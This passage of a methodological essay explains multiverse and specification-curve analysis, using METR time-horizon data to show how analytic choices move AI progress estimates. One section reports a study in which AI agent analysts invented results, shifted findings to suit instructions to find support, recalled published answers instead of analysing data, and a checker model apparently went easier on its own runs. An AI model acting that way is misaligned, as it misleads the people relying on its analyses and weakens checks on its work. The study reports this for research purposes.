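| | Saturating | Respects a maximum score | Data rarely fix the ceiling before scores near it |

### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain choices

Del Giudice and Gangestad complain that published multiverses rarely explain why their options count as interchangeable. Options may differ in ways that are predictable before seeing any results. One may measure the thing of interest better than another, estimate a different effect, or be far less precise because it uses less data. Del Giudice and Gangestad use these differences to sort choices into three kinds.

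A choice is equivalent when its options do the same job about equally well, so any difference in results is noise. Equivalent options belong in the same grid. The minimum number of benchmarks an AI model needs to enter an index is a likely example, provided a stricter minimum removes only a few models. Del Giudice and Gangestad apply this check to rules for dropping outliers. They accept a set of rules that leaves between 283 and 289 cases out of 300, and criticise a published study whose rules left anywhere from 114 to 300.

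A choice is non-equivalent when evidence or theory already favours one option. For a claim about the best AI available, the analyst should fit the trend to record-setting models, because a fit to all releases describes the average product. The fit to all releases should be left out or, if it is interesting in its own right, put in a separate grid.

The third kind of choice is uncertain. The options probably differ in quality, but nobody knows which is better. For claims about the current pace, the start date of the fit is an uncertain choice. If reasoning models changed the trend in late 2024, a fit from 2019 mixes an old rate with a new one. If they didn't, a fit from late 2024 discards five years of good data. Del Giudice and Gangestad advise examining such options separately and treating the analysis as exploratory. Putting both start dates in one grid and taking the median could give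 a rate that is wrong under either assumption.

Deciding which choices are defensible takes judgement. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that used AI to detect personality traits in German politicians' public statements. The original researchers had picked the language model DeepSeek-V3 because it scored highest on a test set. Although that result suggests the other algorithms are inferior and should be left out, Linde and colleagues treated several of them as equivalent. They argued that the test measured accuracy but not whether the remaining errors would bias the subsequent regression, and they acknowledged that readers might object. The same argument applies when an analyst of AI progress trends calls one benchmark the best.

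### Striking out combinations

Options that are reasonable separately can be indefensible in combination. For example, a line with two breaks has six adjustable numbers: a starting level, three slopes and two break dates. If it is fitted to only six releases, it can run through or close to every point whatever the true trend is, so a good fit is no evidence that the trend has two breaks.

Even the S-curves fitted by Krakauer, with four adjustable numbers each, ask a lot of 7 to 10 points. The ordinary AIC is too lenient towards complicated curves in samples this small. The standard correction adds

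2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1),

where n is the number of points and k is the number of fitted quantities, including the amount of scatter around the curve. For the logistic on MMLU, with n = 7 and k = 5, the correction adds 60. For the straight line k is 3, and it adds only 8. With this correction the straight line wins on all five of Krakauer's benchmarks. It doesn't follow that progress is linear, because a straight line would eventually pass 100%. The points are just too few to support anything more complicated. Krakauer's curve for HumanEval also levels off at 104%, so an analyst should fix its ceiling at 100% or leave it out.

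Some combinations are duplicates. A straight line fitted to log-odds is the same type of curve as a logistic from 0 to 100% fitted to raw scores. The two fits differ only in how much weight they give to scores near the ends, so including both counts one idea twice. Other options can only be used with certain other choices. In the grid that Linde and colleagues built for the German study, some settings applied to only one type of algorithm, so the total of 960 specifications comes from adding up smaller grids rather than multiplying all the options together.

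Suppose an analyst wants to forecast when the best AI model will score 90% on a benchmark. The analyst lists two time windows, two sets of AI models, three scales (accuracy, logarithm of the failure rate, and log-odds) and four curves (a straight line, a line with one break, a line with two, and a logistic from 0 to 100%), which makes 48 specifications. The long window contains 12 record-setting models and 8 main releases by the leading developer, and the short one contains 6 and 4. The analyst requires at least two models for each adjustable number in a curve. This allows two breaks only with the 12 record-setting models and one break only in the long window, which removes 15 specifications. The logistic makes sense only on the accuracy scale, which removes 8 more. On that scale it duplicates the straight line in log-odds, which removes another 4. The analyst runs the remaining 21 and publishes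 the 27 rejected ones with the rule that excluded each.

### Drawing the list from independent analysts

A list of choices written by one person reflects that person's habits. In a many-analyst study, several analysts work separately to test the same hypothesis on the same data, and the organisers record every choice they make. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They supplied international survey data, asked each team for a plan before it ran its analysis, and promised co-authorship whatever the result.

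Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. A quarter were significantly negative, 17% significantly positive, and the rest indistinguishable from zero. Some teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 verdicts in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and called it untestable with these data in 12.

The organisers then tried to explain the spread, using 107 coded decisions and what they knew about the researchers' expertise and beliefs. Research design explained 2.6% of the total variance and the researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%. They could not explain 95.2%. Every estimate still follows from its data and code, so the results aren't random. The organisers' method left out decisions that fewer than three teams had made, and it could handle only a few combinations of decisions at once. When Breznau and colleagues applied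 it to 2,304 simulated specifications, 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance. Much of the unexplained share may therefore come from choices that matter only in combination, as happened in the hurricane data.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, since the data included at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, from pensions to housing. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell is right that the 1,253 estimates don't all answer one narrow question. But differences in the question tested probably don't account for most of the spread, because the choice of survey question was among the coded decisions.

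Datasets on AI trends are much smaller, but analyzing them also involves decisions that a list of five headings would leave out. For instance, analysts must decide which score to use when a developer and an outside tester report different ones, and whether a preview version counts as a release.

Organising dozens of human teams is slow and expensive. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used AI agents instead. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, then chose its methods and wrote a report without human help. The three datasets covered red cards in football, the relationship between television news and political views, and a METR trial of AI assistance for programmers. Four language models worked under five sets of instructions, which ranged from a statement that the hypothesis was implausible to open encouragement to search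 for a supportive result. Another AI system checked the 4,946 runs for faults such as invented results, and 3,303 (67%) passed. Results still varied among the runs that passed, and in the television data even the direction of the effect varied.

The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the instructions that most encouraged hunting for support than under the most sceptical ones. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The check rejected more than half of the runs told to look for support and just over a fifth of the others, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The checker was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four language models under study, and it rejected fewer of its own runs than of any other model's. Those runs may have been better, or the checker may have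 been biased towards them.

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, built a list of choices from 204 of the AI football analyses and 19 analyses of the same data by human teams. Their system uses language models to extract decisions from the code, and a person reviews the uncertain cases. Working from code mattered because 7 to 9% of decisions appeared there but not in the written report. Avoiding fixed categories also mattered, because a third of the 1,120 items fitted none of the 21 categories that Bertran and colleagues had used to sort the decisions in these AI runs.

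To tell rival options from separate choices, Balaji and colleagues ask whether one competent analyst could do both things in the same script. A fit can't include all AI models and also only the record-setting ones, so these are rivals. It can use a log scale and start in 2024, so scale and window are separate choices. Balaji and colleagues also measure how divided the analysts are. If a share pᵢ of the analyses takes option i, the effective number of options is

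1 / Σ pᵢ².

An even split between two options gives an effective number of 2, while a split of 90 to 10 gives 1.22. Seventeen choices passed the test for importance, which required that a choice arise in at least a quarter of the analyses and have an effective number above 1.5. This test identifies choices on which analysts disagree, but an option's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. If every analyst copied METR's straight line on a log scale, the effective number of curves would be 1, even if there were a good case for a curve with a bend.

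AI analysts can easily find options that a single author would overlook, but they may share blind spots from their training. Bertran and colleagues do not settle how much their agents' choices overlap with people's. Balaji and colleagues found that adding the 19 human analyses changed their list only modestly, but so few could hardly change a list drawn from 204 by much. In pilot runs for the Bertran study, some agents recalled the published football result instead of analysing the data, and agents given METR's well-known time horizons might do the same. It seems safest to let AI analysts propose options and have people decide which to keep, without treating the number of AI runs that used an option as support for it.

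### Padding and narrowing the grid

The main criticism of multiverse analysis is that whoever writes the list can steer the result. Padding a grid with poor specifications makes a sound finding look fragile. If only one option is justified for each of the five choices, the one sound specification makes up 3% of a grid with two options per choice and 0.4% of a grid with three, so the median mostly reflects the poor specifications.

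Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated this with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression before allowing for imperfect measurement. They combined every available measure, control variable and outlier rule into 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the results were significant. Much of the error came from controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both caused fatigue, and controlling for a shared effect of two variables distorts the apparent link between them. After sorting the choices by their own rules, they had two grids of six specifications each, one for each view of fatigue's causal role.

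Researchers trying to be thorough can easily pad a multiverse without intending to mislead. Del Giudice and Gangestad point to a study of digital technology and teenagers' well-being whose multiverse contained more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. One full questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that roughly 80% of the variation in its scores was signal. A single item had a reliability of about 0.14. In trend analysis, someone who wanted to play down an acceleration could add saturated benchmarks, on which scores have almost no room left to rise.

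Narrowing a grid makes a result look more robust than it is. Linde and colleagues imagine calculating the mean of a billion observations a million times, each time leaving out a single observation close to the mean. The results all agree, but only because nothing important has changed. Similarly, an analyst protecting a claim of fast progress could vary the minimum number of benchmarks in ten ways and the resampling in a hundred, while starting every window in 2024. Linde and colleagues recommend varying a mix of decisions about which data to use, how to measure the thing of interest and which statistical method to apply. For AI trends, the window and the set of AI models are decisions about data, the benchmark and scale are decisions about measurement, and the curve is a decision about method. A grid that varies only one of these three kinds of decision is probably too narrow.

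An analyst could use the three kinds of choice as an excuse to narrow the analysis, by calling any inconvenient option inferior. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers must justify each classification in writing, with evidence or theory. Readers can check a specific reason such as "the window ends in June because scores passed 90%", but a general one such as "recent data are more relevant" gives them little to check.

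Linde and colleagues also want independent experts to review the list before anyone runs the analysis, ideally as part of a journal's review of the plan. Reviewers should see the rejected options too. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed AI-made data analyses to 48 people. Those who saw only one analysis relied too heavily on its result, and showing several reduced this overreliance. Participants seldom suggested specific alternatives of their own. Expert reviewers may do better, but a list of alternatives would probably help them too.

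Some disputes will remain after written reasons and outside review, and the analyst can then report the results with and without the disputed options. Suppose 30 of 40 specifications give an acceleration ratio above 1, and critics object to ten that use a nearly saturated benchmark. If 29 of the other 30 are above 1, the finding depends on whether the critics are right about the benchmark. If only 22 of the other 30 are above 1, the share above 1 barely changes and the dispute hardly matters.

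## Running the grid and testing what the spread means

Interpreting the results of a multiverse analysis is harder than running the specifications. Estimates differ when the analyst's choices matter, but also when the data are noisy, and the two causes can look alike on a plot. A grid of eight specifications for METR's time horizon is small enough to work through by hand and has most of the problems of larger grids.

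### A grid of eight specifications

The horizons below come from the table that METR (2026) published in January with its enlarged set of tasks. They serve only as an illustration and can't support a claim about AI, because METR corrected a measurement mistake in March, according to the update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and its published doubling times draw on more AI models than these six.

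| AI model | Release (days after GPT-4) | Horizon (minutes) | METR's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 764 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 800 | 101 | 58 to 170 |
| GPT-5 | 877 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The grid crosses three choices with two options each. The window covers either all dates or only 2025, which leaves out GPT-4. The set of AI models includes either every model in the window or only the record-setting ones, which leaves out Opus 4 because o3 already had a longer horizon. The method is either a least-squares line, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line, or a line from the first point to the last.

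All eight specifications use base-2 logarithms of the horizon, so a rise of 1 is one doubling and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. For example, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose by log₂(320/60) = 2.415 doublings in 273 days, so the doubling time is 273 / 2.415 = 113 days. Here are all eight results, sorted by size.

| Doubling time (days) | All dates | 2025 only | All models | Record-setting | Least squares | First to last |
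|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113.0 | | ● | ● | | | ● |
| 113.0 | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| 117.9 | | ● | ● | | ● | |
| 120.3 | | ● | | ● | ● | |
| 151.1 | ● | | | ● | ● | |
| 151.4 | ● | | ● | | | ● |
| 151.4 | ● | | | ● | | ● |
| 152.5 | ● | | ● | | ● | |

### Reading the curve

This table turned on its side is a specification curve, with the doubling times in the upper panel and the dots in the lower one. A smooth slope in the upper panel suggests that many choices each matter a little, while a step suggests that one choice matters a lot. In the lower panel, an option matters if its dots bunch at one end.

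Here the curve is nearly flat except for one jump of 31 days. The jump separates all the dots for the 2025 window from all the dots for the full window. The dots for the remaining options appear on both sides.

The analyst measures the effect of a choice by averaging the results for each of its options and comparing the averages. The four specifications that use all dates average 151.6 days, and the four that use only 2025 average 116.1, a difference of 35.5 days. Switching from least squares to first-to-last lowers the average by 3.2 days, and dropping Opus 4 raises it by 0.2 days. The choice of date window accounts for 98% of the variance among the eight estimates.

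An average effect near zero can hide two effects that cancel. Opus 4 had a shorter horizon than its release date would predict. In the full window it is a late release, so it pulls down the end of the line. Dropping it shortens the least-squares doubling time by about a day and a half. In the 2025 window it is earlier than the average release, so it pulls down the start of the line and makes the line steeper. Dropping it there lengthens the doubling time by 2.4 days. The choice of method changes the doubling time by half a day over all dates but by six days in 2025, because an unusual first or last point tilts a short line more than a long one.

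Two pairs of specifications are duplicates. A line from the first point to the last depends only on those two points, and Opus 4 falls between them in both windows, so dropping it changes nothing. The grid therefore has only six different specifications. Duplicates like these are hard to spot in the list of choices, where the set of AI models and the method look independent, so searching the results for identical values is useful.

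The median of the eight doubling times is 136 days, and no specification comes within 15 days of it. Reporting only the median would give the wrong rate for both the full window and 2025. *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being* (Semken and Rossell, 2022) describes a more serious case, in which an influential specification curve had led to the conclusion that technology hardly matters for teenagers' mental health. In a survey of about 75,000 American students, Semken and Rossell found that watching television was associated with fewer suicidal thoughts and using electronic devices with more. A median over both was close to zero, which hid both associations.

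The table has no AI models from 2024, so choosing a window here means deciding whether to include GPT-4. Extending the 2025 least-squares line back to GPT-4's release date gives a horizon of 1.06 minutes, but METR measured 3.5 minutes. The whole step in the curve comes from that discrepancy. In a larger grid, too, it helps to check which data points separate one cluster of estimates from another.

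Larger grids also need different graphics. With 1,728 hurricane specifications, Simonsohn and colleagues plotted the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest. In the supplement to the final version, they replaced the dots with smooth lines showing how common each option is among estimates of a given size. About half of the specifications with the lowest estimates did not control for the year of the storm, compared with about a fifth near the median. Omitting the year was also common among the highest estimates, so it produced extreme results in both directions, a pattern that comparing averages could have hidden.

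Failed specifications belong on the plot too. *A multiverse analysis of cleaning and analyzing procedures of eye movement data* uses grey dots to mark fits where the computer found no stable solution. The plot also has an inset for the fits to log-transformed data, because their coefficients are much smaller than the others. A curve that mixes scales will always have a jump in coefficient size like this, which is another reason to give each scale its own grid.

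### Whether the gap is more than noise

The window averages differ by 35 days, so the result depends on the window. This difference doesn't establish that progress was faster in 2025, because a fit to five AI models would also change if those models had performed slightly better or worse.

The 2025 least-squares fit has a slope of 0.00848 doublings a day, which is a doubling time of 117.9 days. Its five points lie about 0.31 doublings, or 24%, from the line, which gives the slope a standard error of 0.00144. With five points and two fitted numbers, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction, from 0.0039 to 0.0131 doublings a day, or doubling times of 76 to 257 days. This interval contains 152.5 days, the least-squares result for all dates. It is lopsided around 117.9 days because a doubling time is the reciprocal of a rate, so it is better to calculate intervals for the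 rate and then convert them.

Doubling-time estimates across the entire grid span only 40 days, while the interval for this one specification is 181 days wide. A specification curve drawn without intervals would make the doubling time look much more certain than it is. The interval is narrower when all dates are included, from 129 to 187 days, because GPT-4 is so far from the other points that it limits how much the slope can vary.

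These calculations treat each horizon as a known number, but the horizons are uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Moving Opus 4.5 from the low end of that interval to the high end, with the other horizons unchanged, would shorten the first-to-last doubling time for 2025 from 182 days to 76.

That exaggerates the problem, since Kwa and colleagues found that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between AI models, and shared errors barely change the slope. The small table is consistent with this, because METR's intervals correspond to standard errors of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 doublings for each AI model, and the 2025 models lie closer to their line than that.

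But the errors don't cancel completely. The horizons of the strongest AI models depend heavily on the longest tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, using estimates for the rest. If those estimates are generally too long, they inflate recent horizons more than GPT-4's, and the slope is too steep. All eight specifications share this error, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

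### The joint test on shuffled data

A specification curve contains many overlapping analyses, so the usual significance formulas do not apply to it as a whole. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore built a joint test that compares the observed curve with curves from data in which the effect is absent. For the hurricanes, the test goes like this:

1. Choose one number that summarises the curve, such as how many specifications are significant.
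2. Shuffle the names among the storms. This breaks any link between names and deaths but keeps the rest of the data as it was.
3. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and record the summary number.
4. Repeat the shuffling and the full grid, in this case 500 times.
5. Calculate the share of shuffled datasets with a number at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the p-value.

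The real data gave 37 significant specifications. Of the 500 shuffled datasets, 425 gave at least as many, so the p-value was 0.85. The expected count of 86 already suggested that 37 was not unusually high. The shuffles also show how much the count varies by chance, which a formula for independent tests could not.

Shuffling also protects against false positives when the regressions rest on a wrong assumption about the data. In a simulation in the supplement, Simonsohn and colleagues generated data with no effect and analysed them with five such regressions. Each regression alone reported a false effect more than 40% of the time. The joint test, which compared the five with resampled data instead of relying on their formulas, did so about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

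The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that any storm could have received any name. This isn't strictly true even for hurricanes, because storms before 1979 all had names of one gender. It is plainly false for release dates, since nobody could have released GPT-5 in March 2023.

For data without random assignment, the 2020 version of the test removes the effect by arithmetic. specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to a software package for specification curves, explains the procedure. If specification k finds a slope b between x and the outcome y, the analyst replaces y with

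y* = y − b · x,

so that the slope in that specification becomes exactly zero. The analyst then draws rows of data at random with replacement, using the same rows for every specification, and refits the grid each time. Using the same rows preserves the overlap between specifications. *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* applied this version with 500 resamples, because shuffling assumes that someone assigned the explanatory variable at random.

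Coding mistakes in this kind of procedure are hard to see. According to specr, earlier development versions of the software refitted each specification on too many rows, so the simulated curves varied too little and the p-values came out too small. A simple precaution is to run the whole test on many invented datasets with no effect. About 5% of them should give a p-value below 0.05.

### Testing against a constant rate

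Applied directly to AI trends, the joint test's null hypothesis would be that there has been no progress, which hardly anyone believes. Even the data from the five AI models from 2025 are enough to reject it, with a p-value of about 0.01. A more useful null hypothesis is that the horizon has grown at a constant rate, with some scatter, and that the differences between windows come from the scatter.

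The test simulates what the grid would look like if that were true. For the six AI models above, the analyst

1. fits a line to all dates, which gives 152.5 days per doubling and a scatter of 0.34 doublings;
2. keeps the real release dates and generates six new horizons, each equal to the value on the line plus a random error of that size;
3. runs all eight specifications on the new horizons, choosing the record-setting models afresh;
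4. records the average rate in the 2025 specifications minus the average rate in the all-dates ones;
5. repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

Choosing the record-setting models again in each simulated series matters because which models set records depends partly on luck. In some simulated series, Opus 4 will beat o3 and stay in the grid while another AI model drops out. Comparing rates instead of doubling times also helps. Adding the same constant growth to every series changes both least-squares rates equally, so their difference does not depend on the assumed doubling time of 152.5 days.

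For the two least-squares fits to all models, a formula can replace the simulation. If the true doubling time was 152.5 days throughout, the 2025 fit would fall between about 103 and 293 days in 95% of series, a range that includes the observed 117.9. A direct test of the difference between the two rates, allowing for uncertainty about the scatter, gives a p-value of 0.26, so a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

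That result is weak evidence for a constant rate, because the test could have detected only a very large change. With this much scatter, the 2025 fit would have needed a doubling time below about 91 days to reach the 5% threshold. If progress had sped up by a third in 2025, the test would most likely not have detected it.

Small datasets also undermine the resampling. If the analyst draws six rows with replacement from six AI models, GPT-4 is missing from about a third of the draws ((5/6)⁶ = 0.33). In those draws the full window contains the same AI models as the 2025 window, and the gap under study disappears. Shuffling the errors around the fitted line isn't much better. GPT-4 is so far from the other points that the line passes close to it almost regardless of its horizon, so its small error is weak evidence that METR measured that horizon accurately.

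Simulating new errors avoids both problems but requires an assumption about how the errors are related. Independence is the simplest assumption, but it probably overstates how much information the releases contain. OpenAI and Anthropic each built three of the six AI models, and one advance in training can improve several releases in a row. If the simulation ignores these shared gains, its series vary too little, and an ordinary run of good releases looks like a change in the rate of progress.

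The analyst can instead generate correlated errors, with neighbouring releases more alike than distant ones. Six points are too few to estimate the strength of this correlation, so it is sensible to repeat the test with several strengths and report each p-value. If the conclusion changes between zero and moderate correlation, the data are inconclusive. An error that affects all six horizons equally does not change the slope, so the test can leave it out.

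This kind of test also cannot fix a badly chosen grid. specr warns that joint inference is futile when analysts treat non-arbitrary choices as arbitrary. The start of the window is not an arbitrary choice, so the analyst should test the difference between the windows instead of the median of all eight specifications.

### Why the share of agreeing specifications is not a probability

The share of specifications that support a claim depends on which specifications the analyst includes, so it should not be read as the probability that the claim is true. In the small grid, half of the specifications give a doubling time below 130 days. Suppose the analyst adds a third window that begins in January 2024. It contains the same five AI models as the 2025 window, because the table has none from 2024. Eight of the twelve specifications are now below 130 days, so the share has risen from 50% to 67%.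 The median has fallen from 136 to 119 days, although the analyst has added no new information about AI.

A share can be read as a probability when the cases are a random sample from a known population. Specifications are not a random sample, because an analyst picks them from a list that could have been longer or divided differently.

Even when every specification gives an estimate with the same sign, the agreement can be weak evidence of an effect. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson also applied their test to an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious CVs with distinctively Black names or other names. All 90 specifications showed fewer calls back for the Black names. But the specifications were so similar that when Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names, about a quarter of the shuffled datasets also produced 90 estimates with the same sign. They counted these ties as half,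 which gave a p-value of 0.125 for unanimity. The evidence for discrimination came from the size of the effect. The median estimate was 3.1 percentage points fewer calls back, and fewer than 0.2% of the shuffled datasets matched it.

In the hurricane study, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates (nearly 99%) had the predicted sign, but the p-value was 0.16. All four comparisons in the METR grid show faster growth in 2025 than over all dates, and this agreement calls for the same caution. In simulated series with independent errors, the least-squares and first-to-last rates for 2025 have a correlation of about 0.9, so when one is high by chance, the other usually is too.

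Overlap also distorts counts of significant results. *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis* compared such counts with a binomial test, which assumes that each specification has an independent 5% chance of a false positive. By that standard, 7.6% significant results among 288 specifications are more than chance would produce. But the standard can be far off, as the worked example from specr shows. Its 24 specifications differ in the predictor, the control variables and the subgroup. In resampled data with no effect, the 95% range for the number of significant specifications extended up to 10, although 5% of 24 is about one. An analyst who counts significant specifications should compare the count with resampled grids, as the joint test does.

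### Weighting the specifications

A share of specifications is not a probability, though better weights might make it one. A plain median or average gives every specification the same weight. This is easy to explain and leaves the analyst little room to favour a result, but it counts a poor specification as much as a good one.

Semken and Rossell demonstrated the danger with simulated data in which a treatment had no effect on an outcome, but a third variable was related to both. The grid had two specifications, one that controlled for the third variable and one that did not. The estimated effect was close to the true value of zero with the control and close to 1 without it. The median was therefore about 0.5, and the joint test was significant in all 100 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 1,000 observations, and more would not have helped, because the error came from including the specification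 without the control.

Simonsohn and colleagues could reply that their method requires every specification to be statistically valid, and the one without the control isn't. They also say that arguments about control variables are often about theory. But analysts can't always tell in advance which specifications are invalid.

Semken and Rossell recommend Bayesian model averaging, which lets the data determine the weights. A common approximation uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a relative of the AIC that adds k · ln n to the misfit, where k is the number of fitted quantities and n the number of observations. The weight of specification s is

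e^(−BICₛ/2) / Σ e^(−BIC/2),

where the sum runs over all specifications. Semken and Rossell use a stricter version that raises the penalty when there are many candidate variables. In their simulations it gave nearly all the weight to the correct specification, and the error rate fell from 100% to zero.

These weights have limited use for AI trends because they can only compare curves fitted to the same data. They cannot compare a fit to the ECI with a fit to time horizons, or a fit that includes GPT-4 with one that omits it. To compare the two windows, the analyst has to restate them as two curves fitted to the same six points. One is a straight line, and the other bends at the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after which it has the same 117.9-day doubling time as the 2025 fit.

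The BIC gives the bent line 64% of the weight. The AIC with the small-sample correction described earlier gives it less than 0.01%, because for six points the correction adds 12 to the straight line's score and 40 to the bent one's. Both criteria are standard approximations that become reliable when the sample is large. Semken and Rossell's survey covered about 75,000 American students, but with only six AI models, the weights mainly reflect which approximation the analyst picked.

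One can also weight each specification by how well it predicts data it was not fitted to. A least-squares fit to all releases before Opus 4.5 predicts a horizon of 274 minutes for that model, and a fit to only the earlier 2025 releases predicts 455. METR measured 320, so the longer window was more accurate. For GPT-5, the longer window predicts 150 minutes and the shorter one 194. METR measured 214, so the shorter window was more accurate. Weighting each window by the inverse of its mean squared error across the two models, measured in doublings, gives the longer window 47% and the shorter one 53%.

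| Weighting | Weight on 152.5 days | Weight on 117.9 days | Combined doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 133 days |
| Accuracy on the next release | 47% | 53% | 132 days |
| BIC | 36% | 64% | 128 days |
| AIC with small-sample correction | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 152.5 days |

The last column averages the rates and then converts the result to a doubling time. Three of the four methods give a number in the gap between the clusters. Such a number may be acceptable for a forecast, where hedging between two possibilities reduces the likely error, but it doesn't describe the pace of progress in either period.

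Predictive accuracy is the most attractive basis for weights when the purpose is forecasting, because it measures how well each specification predicts and works for any kind of curve. Measuring it takes many more than two test cases, and these should be forecasts of later releases from earlier ones. Filling in a missing AI model in the middle of the series is easier and is weaker evidence of how well a specification predicts the future. Analysts also can't use accuracy to compare specifications that predict different things, such as an ECI score and a time horizon, unless they first convert the predictions to a common quantity.

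The weights can also come from how often analysts choose each specification. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* describes a many-analyst study as a multiverse weighted in this way. These weights are useful for estimating what a typical analyst would report, but they provide little evidence about which specification is best.

### Choosing a specification after seeing the results

Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024), in *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, test each specification separately instead of averaging, and adjust the p-values to account for the analyst having looked at all of them. The analyst can then pick a favourite after seeing the results, with the chance of any false positive across the grid still at the chosen level. PIMA can also identify which specifications show an effect and give a minimum for how many do, whereas the joint test of Simonsohn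 and colleagues can show only that at least one does.

If the null hypothesis is true, each observation is as likely to push the estimate up as down. The test therefore randomly flips the direction of each observation's push, and repeating this many times shows how large the test statistics become by chance. Each round uses the same flips in every specification to preserve the overlap between them.

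Suppose an analyst wants to show that the horizon has grown faster than the 207 days per doubling that Kwa and colleagues reported. Ordinary tests of the four least-squares specifications give p-values of about 0.02, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.16, and the two smallest come from the specifications that use all dates. Reporting only the smallest would be the selective reporting that multiverse analysis is meant to prevent. The Bonferroni correction multiplies it by four, which gives about 0.07. This correction is too strict because the four specifications share most of their data, and PIMA's resampling accounts for that overlap. PIMA normally tests for a zero effect, but Vesely and Andreella (2026), in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, note that their extension can test any other fixed value, such as a 207-day rate.

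Six AI models are still too few for this test. Six observations have only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs, and flipping every sign gives a result just as extreme in the opposite direction, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/64, or about 0.03. With the five AI models from 2025, the minimum is 2/32, or about 0.06, so the result couldn't reach the 5% threshold however fast progress was that year.

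The original PIMA also assumes independent observations. Vesely and Andreella's extension, PIMAX, is for data that come in groups, such as repeated measurements of the same people. It fits each group separately and then flips the signs of whole groups. Grouping AI models by developer would account for some of the correlation between releases, but the number of developers would then determine the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.06 with five developers and 0.03 with six. To get below 0.05, an analyst would need at least six developers, each with enough releases to fit its own trend line. The ECI's data may be large enough for that, but the table used here has two developers with three releases each.

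## How far analytic choices move time horizons and their doubling time

METR estimates the doubling time by converting each AI model's successes and failures into a time horizon, then fitting a trend to the horizons. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they double, so a choice or error in the first step affects the doubling time only if it scales the horizons of older and newer models by different factors.

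METR estimates how long each task takes people by taking the geometric mean of their successful times. The arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher, according to a note by Thomas Kwa of METR. If every task became 25% longer, every horizon would too, and the doubling time would not change. Most of the alternatives that METR has tested on recent data instead shorten the newest horizons and barely change the old ones.

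### Eleven other curves for Claude Opus 4.6

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry of METR refitted the success rates of 20 AI models with eleven alternatives to METR's usual logistic curve. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's suite has no task over 30 hours, so little data constrains the far end of that model's curve, and the choice of curve matters more for it than for weaker models.

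| Alternative | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Logistic, common slope | All AI models share one steepness β |
| Logistic with a ceiling | Success never exceeds 99.5%, even on trivial tasks |
| Logistic with a ceiling and related attempts | Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together |
| Cauchy | Success approaches 100% and 0% much more slowly |
| Weibull | Treats a failure like a death in a survival study |
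| Logistic, least squares | Surprising failures count for less |
| Cauchy, least squares | The same, with the Cauchy curve |
| Local linear | Fits a line around each task length, using the nearest half of the data |
| Monotone spline | A flexible smooth curve that never rises as tasks get longer |
| Isotonic | Straight pieces that never rise |
| Rolling average | Averages all tasks within a factor of two in length |

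For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. Most alternatives shortened the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and lengthened the 80% horizon. A 35% cut is log₂(1/0.65) ≈ 0.62 of a doubling, or about two and a half months of progress if horizons double every four months.

The alternatives mostly push in one direction because the logistic curve predicts too few failures on short tasks. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, so a failure to which the curve gives almost no probability has a large effect on the fit. When the curve predicts 99.9% success, one failure lowers the log-likelihood by −ln 0.001 = 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial for it. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, because a shallower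 curve predicts more failures on short tasks. But a shallower curve also falls more slowly among the long tasks, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length than the results there would suggest.

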